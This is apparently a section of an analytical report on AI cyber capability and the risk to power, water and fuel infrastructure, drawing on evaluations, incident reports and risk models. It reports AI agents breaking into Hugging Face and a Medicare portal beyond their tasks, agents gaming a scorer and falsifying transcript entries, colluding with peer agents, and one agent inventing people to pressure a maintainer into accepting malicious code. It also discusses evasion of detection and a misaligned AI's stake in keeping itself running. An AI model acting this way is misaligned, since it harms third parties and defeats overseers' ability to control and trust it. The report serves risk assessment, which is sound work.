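### "Hardened" targets and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI uses the label "Critical" for models whose cyber capability is above its "High" level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines two ways to reach it:

- Without human help, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks.
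- Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, met this threshold. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating when it launched the model in November. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models.

In a separate evaluation with OpenAI, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' ability to attack computers, concluded that GPT-6 Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular's main test has 226 challenges against current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30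 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". It also discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used products.

This appears to contradict AISI's finding that the same model could reliably defeat a hardened network. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's challenges involve particular products, some of which their makers have spent years securing, while Zero Energy is a whole network that follows many of the recommended practices. An attacker on a network has more options because it can exploit how the owner has connected and configured products, without finding a new flaw in any of them.

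Zero Energy is good evidence for the second part of OpenAI's definition, although the test had no defenders. Irregular's results are evidence against the first part, at least for GPT-6 Astra, which failed every Elite challenge and so does not seem able to find flaws in "many" of the best-protected systems. Irregular's report does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be better.

Neither part covers process knowledge, so the rating is a warning only about the computer skill that an attack on infrastructure needs.

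### Tests with industrial equipment

The consultancy Booz Allen tested process skills more directly in October 2026. It gave leading AI models eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory with unfamiliar industrial systems. Townsend reports that the models met the goal in all eight and changed their approach when blocked. They got from a break-in at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that they also moved a robot arm within minutes.

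Press accounts differ slightly on what the AI did in 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, includes manipulating equipment as well as reaching the network. On either account, the AI was much faster than Sandworm, which took months to reach the control systems it used in Ukraine in 2015, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because a laboratory is far smaller than the networks of three electricity companies and Sandworm had to avoid being noticed.

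The laboratory result goes further than Cooling Tower because real machinery moved. It weakens the idea that unfamiliar industrial equipment alone will stop an AI. But moving a robot arm is simple and its result is obvious. The same was true of stopping the well in Braham, and the town kept its water. Eight laboratory goals can't test for the process knowledge needed to cut off a city for days. Booz Allen also sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results.

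The security company Frenos tested whether AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. The models, which Frenos did not name, produced plans but did not carry them out. Such a study can show that a model knows what an expert would consider, but the attackers who built Triton presumably had a plan too, and their software failed on the real controllers. Frenos, like Booz Allen, also has something to sell. AISI's results deserve more weight on computer skill, and Booz Allen's are more informative about equipment, but neither organization tested a working utility.

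### What the simulations leave out

Simulated controllers do only what their programmers thought to include. Real ones can be decades old, wrongly documented or partly broken, and a command that works on one may crash another. A more realistic test would involve physical equipment, as some exercises for people already do. The SANS Institute built one for NATO's cyber defence centre with nearly 70 physical industrial devices and 100 virtual machines, in which teams had to keep a power generation system running. Tim Conway of SANS said the teams were defending infrastructure that "can't simply be rebooted or patched on the fly".

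AISI's ranges have had no defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Alert staff could make a large difference on a real network, as the failed attacks on Ukraine's grid in April 2022 and on Poland's larger heating plant suggest. Irregular's results are one indication that newer models have not improved much at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of its evasion tests, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it scored higher than Sol on the other kinds of task.

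Speed may partly make up for this, because a model that sets off alarms throughout can still succeed if it finishes before anyone acts on them. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than 16 hours to take over Zero Energy, while even well-monitored industrial organisations took five days to contain ransomware, according to Dragos. The simulation's lack of defenders may be realistic for a small utility with two operators and no monitoring.

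**Unfamiliar processes.** The builders of a range decide what counts as success and make sure it is possible, whereas an attack on a real utility may have no way to succeed. Sandworm needed months to learn the control systems it had reached in Ukraine. An AI might learn a process much faster than people do, but it would first need information about that process, some of which is known only to the staff or can be found only by observing how the plant behaves.

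Testers can reset a simulation after a failure, but staff at a real facility might notice the failure and lock the attacker out. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts, as the newer Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower, has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If staff lock it out after the first failure, its chance stays at 30 per cent. Triton's makers gave themselves away through errors of this kind. A score of 12 out of 12 is more worrying than 3 out of 10 partly because a model that reliable does not need a second attempt.

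The way testers set up a model may also make it look weaker than it is. AISI limited runs on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker with more money could let it continue. The software around a model also affects its results. When Booz Allen first tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness, the program that gives a model its tools and organises its work, closed the gap (Constantin 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*).

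Testers also tell the models what to attack, so a high score means that a model can carry out an attack when asked. The tests don't measure whether it would start one unprompted.

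## AI agents acting outside their instructions, and the access they are given

People chose the targets in Ukraine and Poland, and AISI told the models on its ranges which network to take over. In the summer of 2026, however, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. None of the agents was trying to disrupt power, water or fuel, and no physical effects are known. The incidents show that some agents will break into other systems when the permitted route to a goal is blocked.

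### Hugging Face, Medicare and AISI

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that one agent had set up, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.)

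Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. It lacked the usual safeguards of the public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

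The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). AsiaOne dates the breach to 18 July, which is probably a mistake for 18 June. The documents give 19 June, but it was still 18 June in California. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

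The third incident happened at AISI, whose *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge in July, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

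| Incident | Assigned task | Time before anyone acted | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Exploit flaws in test software | 2 days from the start of the attack | Break-in to the company's servers |
| Medicare portal | Research medical spending | 54 days until OpenAI recorded it, 83 until it told the agency | Loss of non-public data |
| AISI | Solve a cyber challenge | 3 days from the first action | None found |

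The Medicare agency learned of the break-in only from OpenAI's email, which sat unread for almost 36 hours. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two further incidents, which it rated "critical", until months after they happened. By 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026).

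### Harm as a side effect

None of these agents seems to have set out to hurt anyone. In the Medicare and AISI cases, the agent chose unacceptable means to pursue a goal the user had given it. The Hugging Face agents also had an aim their developer would reject, which was to pass the test without solving it. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation.

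Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours took part. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test how much further the agents would have gone. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, and the agreed questions did not include whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The investigators also had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5 per cent of the attack, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6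 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though it had taken part.

In the AISI incident, the agents may not have known that the people they were deceiving were real. If they thought everything was part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence that they were willing to harm people. But a real pump would respond to an agent's command the same way whether or not the agent thought it was in a simulation.

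An agent like these could interrupt a utility's service without meaning to if it had to get through the utility's computers to reach its goal. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline wanted money, and the company's own staff shut down the pipeline in response. A short stoppage or a precautionary shutdown could plausibly happen this way. A regional outage lasting weeks is much less likely, because an agent with some other task has little reason to learn how the plant works or to keep interfering after it reaches its goal.

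### How often agents do this

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of agent runs, so serious incidents are probably very rare as a share of all runs. They were much more common in AISI's test, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, apparently in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

AISI's test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cyber filters, and in some runs mistakenly led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used what an earlier one had left for them. An owner who gives an agent an achievable task and narrow permissions should see a much lower rate of rule-breaking, but probably not zero, because some of AISI's agents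 broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to succeed legitimately.

METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent's deception could have fooled the user even on closer review, but none of the agents effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from their transcripts.

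Wijk and colleagues found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of their records, with false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the false entries they noticed were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer far more often than they were trying to fool a person. Even so, a utility that investigated a fault using only its AI agent's account could reach the wrong conclusion.

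### METR's judgement of the risk from Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less severe kinds. One of the main models it assessed was Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI.

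Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

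The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact it, although it removed nothing.

A low rating that rests mainly on limited capability has to be revisited with each stronger model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a month later that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both papers concern skill at AI research, which is poor evidence of process knowledge, but they do suggest that a judgement about July's models may not hold for the next year's models.

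Anthropic also considers its customers' use of its models less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own internal use. This is mildly reassuring for utilities, which would be customers. But Anthropic can monitor agents on its own network, and would presumably find it harder to see what an agent was doing inside a power company.

### The access utilities grant

An AI agent that a utility has installed starts with the access its job requires, so it doesn't have to get past a login page like the one that stopped Claude in Monterrey, as an outside agent would. The AI closest to the machinery is typically still a narrow predictive model, though Lee describes early adopters putting AI into the control loop. Reliable figures for how many utilities do this are hard to find, so the practice could be anything from a few trials to common use.

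The danger depends on what the AI is used for. An AI that monitors equipment reads measurements and warns staff about failing machines, so it can mislead them but cannot open a valve. An AI used for engineering might draft settings or control programs for a person to check and load. Only an AI used for control sends commands itself. A narrow model that predicts when a bearing will fail is also unlikely to have misaligned aims. The main concern is general-purpose agents, which can plan and use other software.

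Even an AI that only monitors a plant has information that an attacker would value. Volt Typhoon stole sensor readings from American utilities in 2025, and Sandworm seems to have needed months inside Ukrainian networks to prepare its attacks on the grid. A monitoring AI already receives the plant's measurements every day and may have its manuals too, so it would start with much of the material people use to build process knowledge. No published test shows whether current models could use that material to work out how a city's supply would respond to interference.

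The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies sets out four principles:

- Understand the risks that AI brings to operational technology.
- Use it there only where there is a good case for it.
- Set up governance and continued testing.
- Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety and to keep the skills to run a plant without AI. They also prefer sending data out of the operational network to the AI, so that the AI does not need standing access to that network. The guidance deals mainly with error, tampering and over-reliance, but restricting access would also limit what a misaligned AI could do. Utilities are not required to follow the guidance.

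An agent may also end up with more access than its owner granted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started with minimal permissions inside OpenAI's test environment, and by the end of the period under investigation they had administrator rights over one of its internal systems. A small water utility has far fewer security staff than OpenAI and may be less able to prevent this.

Human oversight worked in AISI's most serious case because the maintainer read the proposed code and rejected it. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. An operator who approves dozens of an agent's correct suggestions a day may look less closely at the next one.

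### An AI's own need for electricity

A misaligned AI would have a reason of its own to avoid disrupting the grid, because it runs on computers that need electricity and almost any long-term aim is easier to pursue if it keeps running. It would also need the people who maintain power stations and data centres, at least until machines could do their work. Russia can black out Ukrainian cities without cutting power to its own, but an AI that blacked out the region hosting all its copies would shut itself down.

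This argument is strongest for very large and long outages. Data centres usually have backup generators, so a blackout of a few hours need not stop the computers inside them. An AI with copies on several continents could also keep running through an outage in one region. The argument applies even less to a small town's water supply, which an AI running elsewhere does not need.

It also assumes that the AI cares about continuing to run. Some of the agents at OpenAI acted as though other things mattered more. They volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the group. But the other agents kept running, so this behavior by individual copies does not show that a whole group would give up the electricity they all depended on.

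A more serious weakness is that an AI's need for electricity can restrain it only if it foresees the blackout. Spain's grid operators had strong reasons to prevent a blackout in April 2025, but their response to the oscillations still helped to cause one. An agent with a task to finish in the next few hours might not consider the electricity supply at all.

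## What the cases required and which AI abilities would change it

An AI that wanted to cause a blackout, or did not care whether it did, would still need the means. The incidents so far show what attackers needed to interrupt a service and what obstacles they then faced. AI can already help with some of those obstacles, but not others.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the laboratory tests and the agents that broke rules at OpenAI and AISI, because none of them involved a utility. Preparation covers the time from the earliest known planning or access until the effect, so it includes periods when the attackers may have done very little.

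| Case | Expertise | Access | Preparation | People who lost service | Hours to recovery | What limited the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | None (accident) | None | None | About 50 million | Up to about 96 in the US, over a week of rolling cuts in parts of Ontario | Most of the eastern grid stayed up |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | None (accident) | None | None | 50 to 60 million | 12 to 15.5 | Intact equipment, power from neighbours |
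| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Hackers and centrifuge specialists from two states | An insider carried the code in | About 2 years to the first infection | None | Unknown | The attackers wanted small, hidden losses |
| Triton, 2017 | A state research institute | Safety system | Disputed, from months to 3 years | None | More than 168 | A fault in the attackers' software caused a safe shutdown |
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 20 people who had learned the controls | Control systems of three companies | 6 to 19 months | 225,000 customers | 6 | Crews worked the substations by hand |
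| Ukraine, 2016 | State hackers with purpose-built software | One transmission substation | Up to 31 months | Unknown, perhaps 600,000 households | 1.25 | Manual control, errors in the code |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | State hackers who knew the product | One control system | About 4 months | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, because missiles struck the same day |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Ordinary criminal skill | Office network | Unknown | Unknown | About 132 | Intact pipeline that staff could restart |
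| Volt Typhoon | A skilled state group | Mostly office networks | 5 years or more at some victims | None known | Not applicable | No known attempt to disrupt |
| Poland, 2025 | Disputed | Controllers at small sites, administrator accounts | At least 11 days at one plant, perhaps 9 months at another | None | Unknown, but short | Security software, backups, quick staff |
| US water systems, 2026 | Low | Controllers exposed to the internet | Disputed, perhaps months | Unknown, but few | 1.5 to about 24 where reported | Stored water, manual operation |
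| British power plant, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None | About 96 | The plant was tiny |
| Monterrey, 2026 | AI models and no industrial training | Office network | Unknown | None | Not applicable | Failed logins |

In these cases, the effort involved had little relation to the size of the effect. The two accidents cut off the most people. Stuxnet required the most specialised knowledge but affected no households, while criminals who knew nothing about pipelines stopped nearly half the East Coast's fuel supply because Colonial's staff shut the line. Expertise seems to have given attackers precision, meaning the ability to get a chosen effect from a chosen machine.

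Once attackers had reached the equipment, they rarely lacked hacking skill. Mistakes in software for physical devices, crews who took over by hand, or a full water tower limited the effects of their attacks. Better computer skill alone would not have changed most of those outcomes. The cases are few, though, and the attackers had different aims, so the table is a poor basis for statistics.

### Ukraine and Iberia in person-hours

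Of the blackouts caused by hacking, the 2015 attack in Ukraine has the most reliable count of affected customers. To compare it with the Iberian blackout, we count each Ukrainian customer as three people and use the lower of the published figures for Iberia. We assume Portugal recovered as slowly as Spain, although it finished three and a half hours sooner. We also assume that power returned at a steady rate in both blackouts, so the average person waited half as long as the last person to get it back.

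| | Ukraine, 2015 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People without power | 225,000 × 3 = 675,000 | 50 million |
| Hours until the last reconnection | 6 | 15.5 |
| Average hours without power | 3 | 7.75 |
| Person-hours without service | about 2 million | about 390 million |

The Iberian blackout was therefore about 190 times as large, affecting 74 times as many people for 2.6 times as long. The rougher figure of 4 million given earlier for Ukraine is based on the assumption that nobody got power back until the end. The same assumption would double the Iberian total too, so the ratio would not change.

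Other assumptions change the ratio. The earlier comparison, which assumed an average of five hours in Iberia and the full six in Ukraine, gave about 60. If the 225,000 customers were individuals rather than households, the ratio rises to nearly 600. The gap is very large under any of these assumptions. At the middle ratio, Sandworm would have had to repeat its 2015 attack every other day for a year to match the disruption one accident caused in Iberia in an afternoon and a night, but it took a year to mount a second attack.

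### Getting in and learning the equipment

The evidence of AI ability is strongest for computer skills. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened company network in all 12 runs, though it started with extra access and faced no defenders. Booz Allen tested 18 models, and only Claude Mythos broke in and took control in the harder version, where models started outside the network with no login, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. But a cheap software harness closed the gap between the models, so this skill is no longer confined to the strongest ones.

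States already had the capability these cases required. AI changes more for people who lacked it, and for an AI acting alone, which would otherwise need human hackers. It is still difficult to go unnoticed on a monitored network or to break into the best-secured products.

AI has also made unfamiliar equipment much easier to learn. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) that attackers might once have had to buy a device or study its manuals. Some utilities run equipment of which only a dozen examples exist, and studying it for one victim used to be a waste of effort. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that studying such equipment now takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". He was surely exaggerating. In the experiment Kovacs described, adapting an attack to another controller took hours and hundreds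 of dollars, which is still not much.

The evidence here is moderately strong. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) also reports that Claude helped develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use, and Booz Allen's models met all eight of their goals on unfamiliar industrial systems. But there are few such tests, and security companies ran several of them. *CritBench* (2026), which introduces tests based on digital substations, notes that existing evaluations overwhelmingly cover ordinary IT. This evidence doesn't show that a tool written by AI will work the first time on an old controller in a working plant, where Triton's makers failed.

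### Knowing how one plant behaves

Models are trained on a great deal of engineering text, so general knowledge of how pumps or electrical transformers work is probably no longer hard to get. An attacker also needs facts about the target site, such as which alarms the staff ignore.

The broadest review of the research finds that AI has not removed this requirement. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) examined 226 sources on AI and critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They found that the evidence is best for attacks in which AI assists a person and weaker for AI compromising infrastructure independently. They write that methods that work on office networks may carry over to industrial ones, but using them effectively still depends on understanding the process, its safety limits and the engineering of the particular site.

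The review's search ended in January 2026, before all but the oldest of the models discussed here that were tested on AISI's ranges, so its judgement of independent attacks is probably out of date. Its point about site knowledge has held up better because a smarter model would still have to obtain that knowledge. The review also shows how little research there is on the largest disruptions. It drew on 157 sources for what AI lets attackers and defenders do, but only 23 for how failures spread from one system to another.

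*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) argues that a model can combine scattered public documents into a profile of a plant before any break-in, and that the attacker's picture "may be more accurate than the defender's". That could be true of what equipment a utility owns, if the utility keeps poor records. It is much less plausible for how the equipment behaves under stress, which is often undocumented and can surprise even the operator, as the collapse of Spain's grid did.

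This ability matters most for a large disruption and has the least evidence either way, since no published test has measured it on a real plant. An AI with the right data, such as one the owner had installed to monitor the plant, might do it well.

### Patience, numbers and hands

Sandworm spent up to 19 months preparing its first blackout. People who do such work need salaries and may lose interest, and an AI has neither problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's network cost roughly $10 an hour, so running an agent continuously for 19 months at that rate would cost about $139,000. That cost would not stop a well-funded attacker, or an AI with access to its developer's computers.

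There is good evidence that AI can be patient, but almost none that it can stay hidden for that long. AISI's longest typical runs lasted under two days. The Medicare break-in went unrecorded at OpenAI for 54 days, but the agent had finished and left. There is no public case of an AI keeping secret access to a network for months, as Volt Typhoon did. A misaligned AI would also have to hide from its developer as well as its victim.

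AI can work on many targets at once, though the evidence for this is strong for office networks and thin for industrial ones. About 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated with one another in July 2026, and one small group used AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official who now works for a security company, told Alspach that AI lets attackers "increase your volume and your pace of run-of-the-mill attacks".

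More attackers help most when the same method works at every site, as it did at the American water systems. They help less when each site needs its own study, although an AI that could do one such study might do many in parallel. It would then be limited by the information it could get from each site. Each small utility would also add few person-hours of disruption to the total.

AI helps an attacker least with acting in the physical world. A model can move machinery through its controls, as Booz Allen's models did. But Ukrainian crews ended two blackouts by going to the equipment or switching it to manual control, and software cannot keep a breaker open when an engineer on site can close it by hand. Stuxnet needed a person to carry it into Natanz. Missiles and drones caused the power shortages that have lasted for months in Ukraine.

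An AI could try to pay or deceive people into doing physical tasks for it. In AISI's test, an agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. The refusal is weak evidence about what a more persuasive AI could do, and no public case shows an AI recruiting anyone to interfere with a utility. Without human help, an AI would have to make machines damage themselves, which again requires knowledge of the plant.

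### Has expertise stopped being the barrier?

Practitioners disagree about this. Greig reported that Brian Proctor thinks time has replaced expertise as the barrier. Samuel Linares of the consultancy Accenture told Alspach that the new models can guide someone who knows nothing about OT into doing "very dangerous things". But Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that AI gives attackers "more speed and reach" while the old problems remain, such as exposed equipment and systems that owners cannot easily patch or switch off. Dragos likewise found nothing new in the industrial methods that AI supplied in Monterrey.

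Much of this disagreement is over the meaning of a word. Proctor meant the expertise to turn a published flaw into a working program, and Cunningham would probably agree that this expertise has become easier to obtain, since other experts in the same article say so. Both views also fit the July water attacks, in which the attackers had little to learn because the controllers were exposed.

The two sides still disagree about what happens after the program works. Proctor's side has the stronger argument about short stoppages at poorly protected sites, where expertise is no longer much of a barrier and sometimes never was. But nobody has shown that AI supplies the knowledge people lacked for a regional outage of days or weeks. Linares' "dangerous things" could mean either kind of disruption. All the people quoted work for companies that sell security or advice, so their financial interests give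 little reason to favor one side.

This depends on whether a model can learn a plant's behaviour from the data an intruder can realistically collect. If it can, Proctor's remark would apply to large attacks too, and the time needed could be short.

### Putting a price on an attack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), tries to measure AI's effect on attacks more systematically. It argues that the main danger is a steep fall in the time, effort and money an attack requires. Some stages of an attack have been so slow or demanding that only well-funded groups could manage them. If AI makes those stages much faster and easier, more attackers can complete them.

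The researchers began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven typical kinds of attack. They used incident data and experts' cost estimates to find the bottleneck stages in each, then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 tasks from those stages. It solved 11, and they concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale.

That result is now out of date, but the method has held up better because it looks at which difficult steps have become easy rather than how clever a model is. None of its seven kinds of attack is specifically sabotage of industrial equipment, although Stuxnet appears as an example of one. The published framework therefore doesn't estimate how hard it is to acquire process knowledge.

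The research organisation SaferAI went further and estimated losses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, two of them for the disruption of a small and a large infrastructure facility. Each calculates

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

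An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each of four computer steps and a 1 per cent chance of knowing the plant well enough to cause lasting harm. One attempt in 1,600 would succeed. If AI raised the chance at each computer step to 90 per cent, success would be roughly ten times as likely, but still only about one attempt in 150 would succeed. If AI also raised the chance of knowing the plant well enough to 50 per cent, about one attempt in three would succeed.

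AI can greatly increase an attack's chance of success and still leave it unlikely to succeed. One further ability can then raise that chance abruptly, so both sides of the argument about expertise could be right.

In SaferAI's models, AI at the level of late 2025 raised total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the two infrastructure scenarios, better AI drew relatively more attackers towards large facilities, but successful attacks rose less on large facilities than on small ones. These two results deserve little weight, because the estimates of AI's effect came from AI models playing the part of experts. In a ransomware scenario where human experts also made estimates, they expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The risk models also based AI's ability on two tests of general hacking skill and left out any improvement in defence. Murray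 and colleagues themselves advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

Publishing numbers is still useful. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the approach, notes that predictions using words like "significantly" are hard to prove wrong.

A deeper difficulty is that the approach multiplies up from a baseline of past attacks, and no misaligned AI has deliberately attacked a power grid. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the approach breaks down for an attack that does not yet happen, because its baseline is zero. Somebody would have to estimate directly how often a misaligned AI would try.

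### Deterrence and secrecy

The main objection to this reading of the record is that large attacks may be rare because states fear reprisal rather than because the attacks are hard. If so, an AI with a state's skills and no such fear would be more dangerous than any state has been.

Deterrence should matter least between countries already at war. Yet the confirmed effects of Russian hacking on Ukraine's grid have stayed small even since Russia began bombing the grid. The United States and Iran were at war when attackers struck American water systems in July 2026, with little loss of service. If Iran was responsible, it either could not do more or still feared escalation, so this case is weaker evidence that limited ability kept the damage small.

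The war in Ukraine is some evidence that large cyberattacks on grids are hard, but it is not decisive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that such attacks are hard and that they are easy but deterred. If they are hard, the chance of seeing none in four years of war might be 95 per cent. If they are easy, it might still be 40 per cent, because Russia was already using missiles for the same purpose and Ukraine's defenders were very good. Seeing none should then raise the probability that they are hard from 50 to about 70 per cent. Someone who thinks Russia had every reason to use hackers as well as missiles would raise it further.

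The failures of Triton and of the 2016 attack in Ukraine support the same conclusion, because both seem to have resulted from a lack of ability. Volt Typhoon's unused access is the strongest evidence for the objection, though deterrence is only one possible explanation for it.

Secrecy could also distort the record by hiding successful attacks. This is likely for small incidents, as the mistaken report from the smaller Polish heating plant suggests. But secrecy can hide only the cause of a large blackout, not the blackout itself, and large blackouts are rare. Keith Bell estimates that one or two major outages happen worldwide each year, which implies between 11 and 22 since the 2015 attack in Ukraine. One or two of these might have had a hidden attacker, but it is hard to believe that many did.

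At least 18 Venezuelan states lost power in a 2019 blackout, and President Nicolás Maduro accused the United States of causing it with a cyberattack. According to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence institute, most experts dismissed this and blamed decaying infrastructure, in particular a fire that destroyed transmission lines. Governments can have reasons to blame an outage on an attack that did not happen.

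An unused ability is much easier to keep secret than an event. RUSI notes that US Cyber Command, founded in 2010, first acknowledged an offensive operation in 2016. It also notes that an attacker who reveals a method risks losing the access that method depends on. Some states can probably do more than they have shown, but how much more is unknown.

### The Caracas outage of January 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Maduro in a raid on Caracas, and parts of the city lost power. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise that we have", which much of the press took to mean a cyberattack. If that is right, the United States cut power to part of a capital city by hacking, and Trump's remark partly acknowledged it.

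Some reporting supports the claim. Former officials and security experts told Axios that the outage looked like a military cyber operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* cites a New York Times report in which unnamed American officials said cyberattacks had turned off the lights.

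The evidence of physical attack is much easier to check. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of heavy damage at three or more substations, including what appear to be large bullet holes. Experts who reviewed the material said the damage alone could explain the outages. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command has confirmed that a cyberattack caused them.

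The size of the blackout is also uncertain. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate whose team works in the country, told CyberScoop that few areas lost power and that the outage lasted a couple of hours. Experts took its length as a sign of physical damage, because the effects of hacking are easier to reverse. This is weak evidence, since the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine left some customers without power for six hours, and the bullet holes are a better sign of physical damage.

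A cyberattack may well have contributed, perhaps by cutting power briefly before the strikes or by showing planners where to aim, but it is unproven that hacking alone cut off anyone's power. Even if hacking caused the whole outage, the operation would add little to the known upper limit. One of the world's most capable militaries cut power to part of a city for a few hours, and it was attacking a grid that Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, called "an easy cyber target". Montgomery thought it had probably taken months to find the cyber targets and days to prepare the physical ones.

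The United States was not deterred from cutting power in Caracas during the raid, and it still used explosives. RUSI argues that once a military operation is under way, bombing offers a certainty that cyberattacks struggle to match. An AI without bombs would have to rely on less certain cyberattacks.

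## Which defences have held

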